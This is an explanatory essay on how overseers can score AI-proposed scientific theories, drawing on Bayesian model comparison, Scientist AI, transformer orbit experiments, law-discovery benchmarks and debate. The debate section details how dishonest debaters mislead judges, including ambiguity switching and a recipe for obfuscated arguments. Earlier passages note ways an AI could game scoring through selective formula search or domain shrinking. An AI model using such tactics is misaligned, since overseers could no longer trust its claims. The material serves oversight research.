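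In their main simulation, Yang and Zhu generated DNA for four species that had all split from a common ancestor at once (a "star" tree), with some DNA positions changing faster than others. They then analysed the data with a model in which every position changes at the same rate, and considered only three trees, each pairing the species differently. All three trees are equally wrong, so a biologist would want each to receive about a third of the probability. Instead, one tree received more than 99% of the probability in 8% of the datasets with the shortest sequences and in 97% of those with the longest.

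Another simulation is closer to real research because one of the three trees was true. The branch that distinguished it from the other two was very short, with 0.002 expected changes per position compared with 0.2 on the outer branches. The analysis again wrongly assumed equal rates. Yang and Zhu ran 1,000 datasets at each length.

| DNA positions | Datasets that gave wrong trees over 99% | Datasets that gave the true tree under 1% |
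|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 16.6% | 25.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

The errors became more frequent with ten times as much data and disappeared with a thousand times as much. These comparisons are deliberately close. Bayesian comparison does well when one theory is much less wrong than the rest, but rival theories at the frontier of a science are often closely matched.

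A Bayesian could call the false certainty "user error", since the user left the true model off the list. Yang and Zhu reply that biologists have spent three decades building richer models, and that a method shouldn't be so sensitive to the mistakes that remain in them. Some biologists have proposed giving the star tree a prior probability, which is like adding the 0.5 model to the coin problem. This removes the paradox in simulations, but the star tree's simultaneous split may be biologically implausible, and the results become extremely sensitive to the prior.

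### Scoring predictions without choosing a true model

An overseer can instead use cross-validation, which measures how well each model predicts data it wasn't fitted to. The overseer repeats the test, holding out different parts of the data. Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out a single observation each time.

The coin models have no parameters to fit, so their log scores are the same as before, but the overseer reads them differently. After 5,050 heads, the 0.6 model leads by 0.0041 per toss, with a standard error of 0.0041. An overseer who looks at this average and its uncertainty can't tell the two models apart from the data. The Bayesian odds instead use the total lead in log score, which is 40.

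Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in 1973, estimates the same kind of predictive score without setting data aside:

AIC = 2 × (number of fitted parameters) − 2 × (best total log score on the data)

A lower AIC is better. Each fitted parameter lets a model match some of the noise in its own data, which inflates its total log score by about 1 relative to fresh data, and AIC's first term corrects for this. Mervyn Stone showed in 1977 that AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation agree in large samples if the model is right. If the model is badly wrong, the number of parameters can be a poor estimate of the inflation, and cross-validation is safer.

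AIC does little to discourage patching. Adding a fitted correction of 43 arcseconds to Newton's prediction adds one parameter, for a penalty of 1 on the log scale, but improves the fit to a single modern measurement by about 2,188. AIC doesn't prevent overconfidence either. Statisticians sometimes turn AIC into weights for averaging models, but for the coins, which have no fitted parameters, those weights equal the Bayesian probabilities, so they are just as overconfident. Yang and Zhu add that AIC can rank evolutionary trees but doesn't measure confidence in the top-ranked one.

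Stacking drops the assumption that one of the models is true. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) choose the weights that give the mixture of all the models the best leave-one-out score, which can be computed with any proper scoring rule. If the 0.6 coin has weight w, the mixture's probability of heads is 0.4 + 0.2w. After 5,050 heads, the best value of w is 0.525, which gives a probability of 0.505. Bayesian averaging of the same models gives 0.6. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives a Bayesian justification for this use of cross-validation, including when a true model exists but nobody can write it down.

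Stacking works so well here because the truth lies between the two models and a toss has only two outcomes. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) notes that weighted mixtures cannot reproduce truths that don't arise from mixing the models. For example, mixing the forecasts of Newton's theory and the imaginary rival that overshoots Mercury's advance gives two narrow peaks, 43 arcseconds to either side of the right answer, with almost no probability in between. The mixture scores about as badly as either theory alone. Averaging the two predicted numbers would give exactly the right answer, but stacking averages probabilities. The 0.6 coin gets a weight of 0.525 because that makes the mixture predict well, so the weight is not a credence that the coin model is true.

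All these methods need test data that resemble the cases where someone will use the model. Astronomers in 1850 had no such data for high speeds. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee that a model's parameters mean what their names suggest. *Cross-validation to select Bayesian hierarchical models in phylogenetics* gives the example of a constant-population model fitted to DNA from a growing population, which produces a highly misleading estimate of the population's size.

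### Scoring within a declared domain

The overseer could also let an AI system declare where its theory applies, and score it only there. A system might claim that Newton's laws predict the motion of the planets to within one part in 10 million of the total angle travelled. For Mercury that is about 54 arcseconds a century, so the claim is true even though Newton's laws are off by 43 arcseconds.

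The system might shrink the domain until nothing difficult is left, or exclude Mercury once its predictions for Mercury have failed. It should therefore have to declare the domain before the test, and define it by conditions such as speed and strength of gravity instead of by named cases. The overseer can also give a fixed, modest score for every question outside the domain. The system then benefits from answering whenever it expects to score higher than that, and a proper scoring rule still rewards it for honest credences when it answers. The system will abstain from every hard question if the fixed score is too high, and will never place a question outside its domain if the score is too low.

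### Should old evidence count as much as new?

Astronomers had known about Mercury's 43 arcseconds for decades when Einstein derived them. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that evidence already known in this way is a problem for Bayesians. If a scientist is already certain of the evidence E, then P(E) = 1 and P(E | N) = 1 for any theory N, and Bayes' theorem gives P(N | E) = P(N). Mercury's orbit would then have given general relativity no support.

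Many Bayesians answer that the scientist should ask how probable E would have been without that knowledge. Others hold that Einstein learned a new fact in 1915, namely that his theory implies the 43 arcseconds, and that this discovery raised the theory's probability. On either answer, old evidence counts, and the likelihood ratio does not depend on whether the theory or the measurement came first. The historian Stephen Brush found that physicists mostly did not give more weight to the bending of starlight, which Einstein predicted before it was measured, than to Mercury's orbit.

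The case for preferring new evidence is that a theorist may have built the theory to fit the old. AIC penalizes parameters fitted to the data, but not theories that someone tried and discarded. Suppose an AI system tries 1,000 formulas whose predictions for Mercury's extra advance fall at random between 0 and 100 arcseconds. About 13 will land within 0.65 of the right answer by luck. If the overseer sees only one of these, it will look as successful as Einstein's theory. Old evidence can therefore count fully if the overseer knows how many theories the system tried and what it adjusted. Otherwise new measurements are worth more, because the system could not have selected a theory to fit them. They are also worth more if the old answers were in the system's training data.

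### Probability as a bet on the closest theory

Vassend proposes reading a theory's probability as the credence that it is the closest to the truth of the theories being compared, so false theories need not all get zero. In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018) he shows that such credences depend on how one measures closeness, and therefore on one's goals. Suppose meteorologists use straight lines to relate a storm's air pressure to its highest wind speed, though they know the real relation is curved. An engineer designing a building to withstand storms cares about the largest error. Given that wind speed changes slowly with pressure, some very steep lines can't be closest by that measure and should get a probability of zero. If closeness meant the smallest gap between the line and the true curve at any point, every line that crossed the curve would be perfect, and steep lines would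 deserve more credence because they are more likely to cross it.

Vassend compares this with the philosopher Jan Sprenger's suggestion to interpret the probability of a false theory as the probability that it would be true if one of the theories on the list were true. Vassend argues that each interpretation can be translated into the other, because ranking theories by closeness to the truth also ranks possible worlds by closeness to ours. Niiniluoto, in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), thinks that this is basically right but that the technical details need correction.

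The coins show a problem with using the closeness reading alongside ordinary updating. After 5,050 heads, someone who began with no opinion about the coin's real rate of heads should have a credence of about 0.84 that the rate is above one half, and so that 0.6 is the closer model. Applying Bayes' theorem to the two models alone gives the 0.6 model a probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. In his paper, Vassend concentrates on the probabilities that scientists assign before they see data. An overseer who adopts his reading still needs a way to update that doesn't assume one of the models is true.

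### Scientist AI

These problems matter for a proposal to build an AI system around Bayesian comparison. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, to develop an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. He and his colleagues call their design Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The design weights each theory by

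posterior probability ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × P(data | theory)

Each extra bit of length therefore lowers a theory's score by 0.69 on the log scale. This gives unifying theories an advantage that a score for forecasts alone does not. Suppose stating general relativity took 1,000 more bits than stating Newton's laws. Its score would fall by 693, but one modern measurement of Mercury would raise its score relative to Newton's by three times that amount. A correction that adds 43 arcseconds to Newton's figure might take only 50 bits, so on Mercury alone the corrected Newtonian theory would score higher than relativity. But it would need another correction for the bending of starlight and another for clocks near heavy bodies, while the 1,000 extra bits for relativity already cover all three effects.

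Nobody can add up this product over every possible theory, so the plan is to train a neural network with methods such as generative flow networks. The network learns to produce theories in proportion to a score that can be computed for one theory at a time. The training loss reaches zero only when the network produces each theory with its posterior probability. Ordinary training can settle on one of several explanations that fit equally well, but this objective trains the network to cover all of them. The inference machine then averages their predictions.

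Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more general objective, which must be zero when the system's answers equal the posterior probabilities and positive otherwise. The system treats most text as a record that someone made a claim, and estimates separately whether the claim is true. Training must never reward the system for the effects of its answers. It would therefore gain nothing by arguing persuasively for a false theory, whereas it could if an overseer's own credences set the reward. Bengio and colleagues also claim that more computing power brings the answers closer to the posterior.

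However, a system that met this objective perfectly with only the two wrong coins on its list would forecast heads with a probability of 0.6 after 5,050 heads. More computing power would bring an imperfect system closer to that wrong answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that averaging protects against overconfidence, because the system should report a substantial risk if two explanations are equally good and one implies that an action is harmful. But two equally wrong theories almost never fit a large dataset equally well. If only the 0.4 coin implied harm, the average would give it almost no weight.

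A more cautious rule has the same weakness. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. An overseer can therefore set a threshold lower than that, keep every theory above it, and act on the one that predicts the most harm. With a prior of 0.001 and δ of 0.01, the threshold has to be below one in 100,000. The proof requires the true theory to have a positive prior, but in the coin example the true theory isn't on the list. Even a threshold of one in 100,000 would discard the losing coin, along with its warning.

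Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one correct model is on the list. They defend this by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which should be able to express every known scientific model. This answers the objection in principle, since a list that long includes the fair coin. But if the true theory were 1,000 bits longer than the wrong coin models, it would need about 34,000 tosses to catch up, and until then the wrong models would score higher. The network also has to find the true theory, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that it may miss good ones. The paper proposes giving it every existing human theory as a starting point. That ensures it considers Newton's and Einstein's theories, but it could still miss theories that no one has proposed yet.

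The 2026 paper calls a system honest if it reports the posterior without trying to influence anyone, even though the posterior can be mistaken if the models are misspecified, the data too few or the prior bad. For errors of approximation, Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. These measures allow for the gap between the network and the posterior, so they would not help with the coins, where the network could match the posterior exactly and show no uncertainty. The error would show up in a separate check of whether the favoured theory fits the data at all, like the one that found 5,050 heads to be 19 standard deviations too few.

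### Newton's score depends on the company and the data

On Vassend's reading, Newtonian mechanics gets a posterior probability near one when compared with Aristotle's physics, but practically zero when compared with Einstein's after one modern measurement of Mercury. For a stone dropped from a tower, Newton's and Einstein's theories get equal held-out scores, and stacking can split the weight between them in any way without changing the forecast. Within a declared domain and tolerance, Newton's laws get close to the maximum score.

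In Scientist AI, the shorter theory would have the better odds when Newton's and Einstein's laws predict the stone's fall equally well. If Newton's laws were 1,000 bits shorter than Einstein's, the odds based only on records of falling stones would be about 10³⁰¹ to 1 in Newton's favour. Adding the measurement of Mercury would change them to about 10⁶⁴⁹ to 1 in Einstein's favour.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a way for approximate theories to keep some weight. Predicting the behaviour of a large molecule from quantum physics takes too much computation, so a system with limited resources would underestimate how well quantum physics fits the data and would give more weight to chemistry's approximations. Newton's laws could keep weight in the same way for predictions about bridges. But this weight comes from the system's errors in evaluating the better theory,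 so it would shrink as the system gained computing power, even though Newton's laws would be just as useful to an engineer.

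## Transformers trained on planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's laws

A reader of a theory can see whether its forecast for Mars comes from a law of gravity or from a table of past positions. A trained neural network contains only millions of numbers, so its overseer usually has to score its outputs. Planetary orbits are useful for testing what these scores miss, because physicists know the laws that govern them.

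In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict orbits. They then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics.

### Ten million solar systems

Each simulated solar system had a star and between one and ten planets, on orbits shaped like those of known planets around other stars. The researchers recorded every body's position at regular intervals and trained the transformer to predict the next positions from the earlier ones. A transformer works with tokens, which are items from a fixed list, so the researchers divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. The network had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million solar systems, or 20 billion tokens.

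The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. The transformer's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeats the planet's last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

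Testing on held-out data guards against memorization, but here it could not show whether a system had learned Newton's laws or only Kepler's ellipses. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was practically a perfect ellipse, and a system that could only fit ellipses would have scored just as well as one that calculated forces.

### The inductive bias probe

A few data points fit many rules, and every learner leans towards some of those rules over others. Computer scientists call this tendency the learner's inductive bias. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should lean towards rules that use Newtonian quantities, even on a new task.

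In a simple example from the paper, a counter starts at the first of five positions in a row and moves along it. The network trains only on lists of moves and learns to predict legal next moves. The lists "right" and "right, right, left" both leave the counter on the second position. Each position then gets a random label, 0 or 1, and the network trains a little further on a few labelled lists. A network that tracks the counter's position and learns that "right" has the label 1 will also give 1 to "right, right, left", but one that relies on something else, such as the length of the list, may not.

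For orbits, the probe works as follows:

1. Postulate a world model by listing the quantities that determine everything else, called the state. In Newtonian mechanics these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the output is a different weighted sum of the state quantities.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
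4. Give all the copies the same new inputs, and measure how similar their predictions are for each pair of inputs.
5. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly. A network that extrapolates by the state will treat two inputs as similar whenever the oracle does.

The probe checks only whether the network extrapolates in a way the postulated world model allows. It doesn't mark individual predictions as right or wrong, because such a small set of examples can reasonably be extrapolated in more than one way. The orbit transformer did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

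### A different law of gravity for each sample

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

The researchers repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems of one planet each. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so positions alone don't reveal it. They therefore gave the transformer the true force at two moments of every test orbit, which left distance as the only thing that could change the answer. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted forces in five random samples.

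| Sample | Formula that best matched the transformer's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. As a check, the researchers ran the same search program on the forces predicted by an oracle, which averaged the two training examples with the most similar masses and distances. The program recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the data and the program were good enough to find it.

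The table shows that the predicted forces follow no simple law. Vafa and colleagues go slightly further and conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But a formula search returns some formula even for errors with no pattern, so the table doesn't show that the network contains five laws. The failure itself seems robust. When the researchers trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, the search returned m₁/e^r. Leading language models of mid-2025 also did mostly poorly when given an orbit and ten of its force values in a prompt that didn't mention force.

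### Othello boards

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such networks learn instead. After training on 20 million games, a transformer proposed a legal move more than 99% of the time. But on the probe, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no prior training, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84 respectively.

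Many different boards allow the same legal moves, and a network that only has to predict moves can treat those boards as the same. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The transformer was also worse at telling boards apart when they had the same legal moves (0.46) than when they did not (0.63).

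Training on games still helped when the transformer was fine-tuned on more data than the probe provides, raising its accuracy at judging which player had more pieces from 75% to 96%. A network can therefore score low on the probe and still have learned a good deal about the board.

### Three changes to the design

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to the network's design and made three changes.

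Each bin is represented at the start of training by a random list of 768 numbers, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues first checked how well the network released by Vafa's team had learned this, using linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal numbers fitted to match a known quantity. The best match to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. A network that represents position this poorly can hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on distance.

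Using fewer bins improves the map. In experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Bins that are too wide make predictions coarse, however, so the researchers switched to feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers, which need no map.

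Vafa's team had found that plain numbers worked worse than bins, apparently because small errors pile up when a network predicts many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions. In Liu's tests, the simulated planet often fell into its star or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this by teaching the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, plain numbers worked better than bins at every size of training set.

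### Two positions or a hundred

Even with both changes, the network represented forces precisely only after Liu and colleagues reduced its context, the number of past positions it could use, from 100 to two.

Two positions are enough in Newtonian mechanics. If Δt is a short time step, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. For example, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star whose pull is 1/r², with a time step of 0.2, as in Liu's simulations, moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199) in the next. Gravity pulls it towards the star by 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions can't predict well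 unless it calculates something equivalent to that pull, but one given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

Linear probes detected this difference inside the networks. The table shows how well the probes could recover the force, the ellipse's long and short axes, and a vector that gives the ellipse's direction and elongation.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
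|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. An overseer who rewarded only accuracy would therefore have chosen it over the network that represented forces. That would be reasonable if the overseer only wanted to predict where these planets will be. But the ellipse stops being useful once a spacecraft fires its engine or a second star passes by, while a model of forces can add the new force to the old one.

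Liu and colleagues only speculate that their Newtonian network would cope with such cases. Linear probes can read the force from the network's internal numbers, but this doesn't show that the network would use the force on a new task, and the team did not run Vafa's probe. Their setup was also easier because every orbit had a star of the same mass, so the network never had to infer it. They showed the network only two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two, but researchers in a new science wouldn't know how much of the past to hide.

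### When nobody knows the right world model

The network's near-perfect predictions of orbits didn't show whether it had learned forces, but training it on a new task did. The inductive bias probe makes this kind of test systematic, but the overseer has to postulate a world model first, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

An overseer without the right world model can still compare several candidate models. For Othello, the researchers tried two, the full board and the set of legal moves, and found that the network relied partly on the legal moves. Such a comparison shows which theory a system uses to extrapolate, but not which theory is true.

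An overseer could also test transfer without postulating any state, by holding back a whole kind of measurement instead of a random part of the data. For example, it could reward a system trained on prices and unemployment for learning to predict wages well from few wage figures. In Othello, networks that did better on the probe also tended to be better at learning to answer new questions about the board. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the question, but they were based on only a handful of networks.

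The probe can also penalize a system for having a better theory than the overseer. Nineteenth-century chemists treated all chlorine as one substance. A system that distinguished chlorine's two stable isotopes would have given different answers for samples the chemists considered identical, and the probe would have counted this as a failure.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, calls the underlying problem ontology identification, which means finding what in an AI system's model of the world corresponds to human concepts. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there. If the system's model tracks individual atoms, nothing in it is exactly "the diamond", so any translation into the owner's terms is approximate. For instance, there is no settled answer to how many atoms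 a thief could replace before the diamond counts as stolen. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore ask for honest answers only to questions that have a clear answer in human terms. Even these answers are hard to train for, because a system that translates its own model and one that predicts what a human would conclude give the same answers wherever humans can check, much as a model based on forces and one based on ellipses give the same orbits.

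### How benchmarks score partly correct laws

Since 2025, several research groups have built benchmarks in which AI agents must discover laws of nature, often in simulated worlds with an altered version of a familiar law, so agents can't pass by recalling a textbook. The builders know the correct law, so they can test different ways of scoring an answer that is partly right.

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) altered 12 laws of physics to make 108 new ones, for example by changing an exponent. Their main score gives a formula 1 if it has exactly the right form, whatever its constants, and 0 otherwise. If gravity in the simulated world weakens with distance to the power 1.5, Newton's inverse-square law gets 0, the same as a formula that leaves out distance. GPT-5, the best model they tested, found the right form in 75.9% of tasks. Tiny measurement noise cut the accuracy of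 a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, by 12–16%, while the numerical error of its formulas stayed fairly stable. The benchmark reports that error as a separate, graded score. *Explore, Then Commit* (2026) points out that the graded score ignores signs, so a force that pushes can get the same score as one that pulls.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, divide each error by a tolerance that they declare in advance:

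prediction score = 1 / (1 + average of error ÷ tolerance)

A formula that is always off by exactly the tolerance gets 0.5, and one that is off by ten times the tolerance gets 0.09. The benchmark also records whether the formula is exactly right, and has an AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, score the agent's explanation. On altered versions of laws from recent papers, GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula in only 16.7% of runs when it chose its own experiments, but it gave its own explanations an average score of 0.988 out of 1. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 0.815 for its explanations and only 0.06 for its predictions, so a reward based on explanations alone would have been high for formulas that predicted poorly.

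A written marking scheme can give partial credit for the idea behind a law. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, wrote one for each of 22 simulated worlds. In a world where the force fades exponentially at long range, an agent gets:

- 10 points for identifying the fading and its approximate scale
- 7 to 9 for the fading without the right scale
- 4 to 6 for an attractive force that follows an ordinary power law
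- 1 to 3 for the wrong kind of law

One agent proposed an inverse-square law in a world where gravity weakens more slowly with distance. Its predictions passed easily, with an average squared error of 0.0005, but its explanation scored 5 out of 10. Newton's own law is similar, in that it predicts accurately but is not exactly true. The agent still failed the benchmark, because passing requires at least 9 points for the explanation as well as accurate predictions.

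Other schemes give partial credit. In tasks on gene networks, *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) counts how many links an agent got right. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a published formula and adds new terms to it in a simulator. An agent scores 0.5 for recovering only the published formula, 0.75 for also finding most of the new terms, and 1 only for the complete law.

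Huang and colleagues also use real data for which nobody knows the true law. A formula's fit scores 0.5 if it predicts held-out data as well as the best published formula, and 0.75 if it halves that formula's error. A separate score counts how many scientific requirements the formula meets, such as sensible behaviour at extreme values. This second score drops to zero if the agent's formula includes a lookup table or too many fitted constants. When two models submitted formulas for the same problem, the one with the better fit also did better on the requirements only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula predicted a peak that doesn't exist.

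Models that fitted real data better on average also tended to recover more of the simulator's hidden laws, with a correlation of 0.83. Across problems within GPT-6's results, however, the correlation between fit and recovery was only 0.06. Good fit is therefore some evidence about which model is better at finding laws, but hardly any evidence about whether a particular law is right.

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 26 research problems that scientists have only partly solved. It scores their predictions and uses 306 yes-or-no questions to check whether their theories explain or establish particular insights. GPT-6 Astra came close to the human scientists on prediction (47.4% against 48.8%) but scored only 29.4% on insight, against their 69.7%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest insight score among the AI systems, at 42.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the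 humans, because many of the questions come from insights that scientists had already published. An agent with a different but equally good theory might get little credit.

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) scores forecasts of what happens under new interventions, which requires no answer key. An overseer can do this wherever experiments are possible, and it is closer to the transfer test than testing on more held-out data of the same kind.

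### What Newton would get

For a planet circling the Sun, general relativity in effect adds a small extra pull to Newton's. This extra pull weakens with the fourth power of distance, and for Mercury it is about 8 parts in 100 million of the total. The table shows roughly the reward an agent would get for submitting Newton's law in a simulated world with that extra pull.

| Scoring method | Score for Newton's law |
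|---|---|
| Exact form, as in Zheng and colleagues | 0 |
| Credit for the published formula, as in Huang and colleagues | 0.5 |
| Marking scheme for explanations, as in Wiemann and colleagues | perhaps 5 out of 10 |
| Prediction with a tolerance of 1%, as in Zhao and colleagues | 0.99999 |
| Prediction with a tolerance of 1 part in 10 billion | 0.001 |

A reward for predicting orbits would give Newton's laws almost full marks, but it would give the same score to a system that only fits ellipses. The inductive bias probe would distinguish the two. It tests whether a system extrapolates from the right quantities, here masses, positions and velocities, so a slightly wrong law that uses them loses almost nothing. For slow planets, the probe would therefore give Newton's laws nearly the same score as Einstein's. An overseer who wanted to reward the step from Newton to Einstein would need a more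 precise test, such as whether the system correctly predicts the advance of Mercury's perihelion.

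## Debating physics problems before a judge who does not know the answer

An overseer who knows little physics would not think to test a theory of motion against the precession of Mercury's perihelion, but a second AI system might if it were rewarded for finding the theory's weakest point. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based a training method on this idea in *AI safety via debate*.

Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most useful and true information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. After training, users need only the opening answer and can get it without running the debate.

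Suppose two systems debate where the judge should go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed everything that matters in choosing a holiday, but now only has to decide how long a passport takes. Debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test in each setting.

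### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program whose running time may grow only as a fixed power of the question's length. By itself, this program can solve the problems in a class called P. If an AI system proposes a solution and the program checks it, much as a person can check a completed sudoku, together they can solve the problems in the class NP. Each further round of objection and reply extends the range. If the number of rounds can also grow as a power of the question's length, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

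Suppose, for example, that the judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to count the primes below a million. There are 78,498 of them, and a debater claims 78,499. Its opponent asks how many lie below half a million. The counts for the two halves have to add up to the claimed total, so the debater must misstate at least one of them. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the debater has to split it again. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A range up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would need only about 1,000 splits.

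*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for essentially this class of problems, the judge needs to read only a tiny part of the transcript. The size of that part grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move, and that the judge can check the last step. In a first experiment, the judge was a neural network that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Neither could lie about a pixel's colour. *AI safety via debate* notes that debate needs evidence like this, which the debaters cannot falsify. For example, debating the result of a coin toss is not useful if the coin stays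 hidden.

### An ice cube with a bubble in it

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tried debate with human experts in the second half of 2019. They used short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a wrong answer by any means. The team wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not just a statistical edge, so they aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

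In the early debates, which had few rules, dishonest debaters pretended to misunderstand questions, asked new ones to gain time and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. Even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer.

The team then introduced a structure like the one for counting primes. Each debater made two to four claims in no more than 250 characters and objected to the other's claims. The next round dealt with just one disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

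This gave dishonest debaters a new way to mislead the judge, because short claims are ambiguous. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displacement need not rise. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement determines whether the water spills over, but that displacement doesn't change. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

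The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of its opponent as it was when it made the claim, before anyone knew which step would be attacked. The copy has to commit to one meaning, or the judge can treat its inconsistent answers as evidence. Researchers can copy an AI system but not a person, so for human debaters the team had to improvise, for example by bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

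### One false step among a thousand

Cross-examination seemed to help, but the team found no remedy for long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call these obfuscated arguments and explain how to make them. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, but an expert may not know which. Splitting both the same way gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random will find it true 99.9% of the time.

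The honest debater may know from other evidence that F is false, but can say only that the argument for F must contain an error somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

This undermines the claim about PSPACE, which assumed debaters who could find any flaw. Debaters with limited computing power can establish only conclusions whose arguments are short enough to check or still hold despite a few errors. Barnes and Christiano add that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step. A physicist's sense that a theory is on the right track is often like this.

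### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which nobody has to find the false step:

1. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
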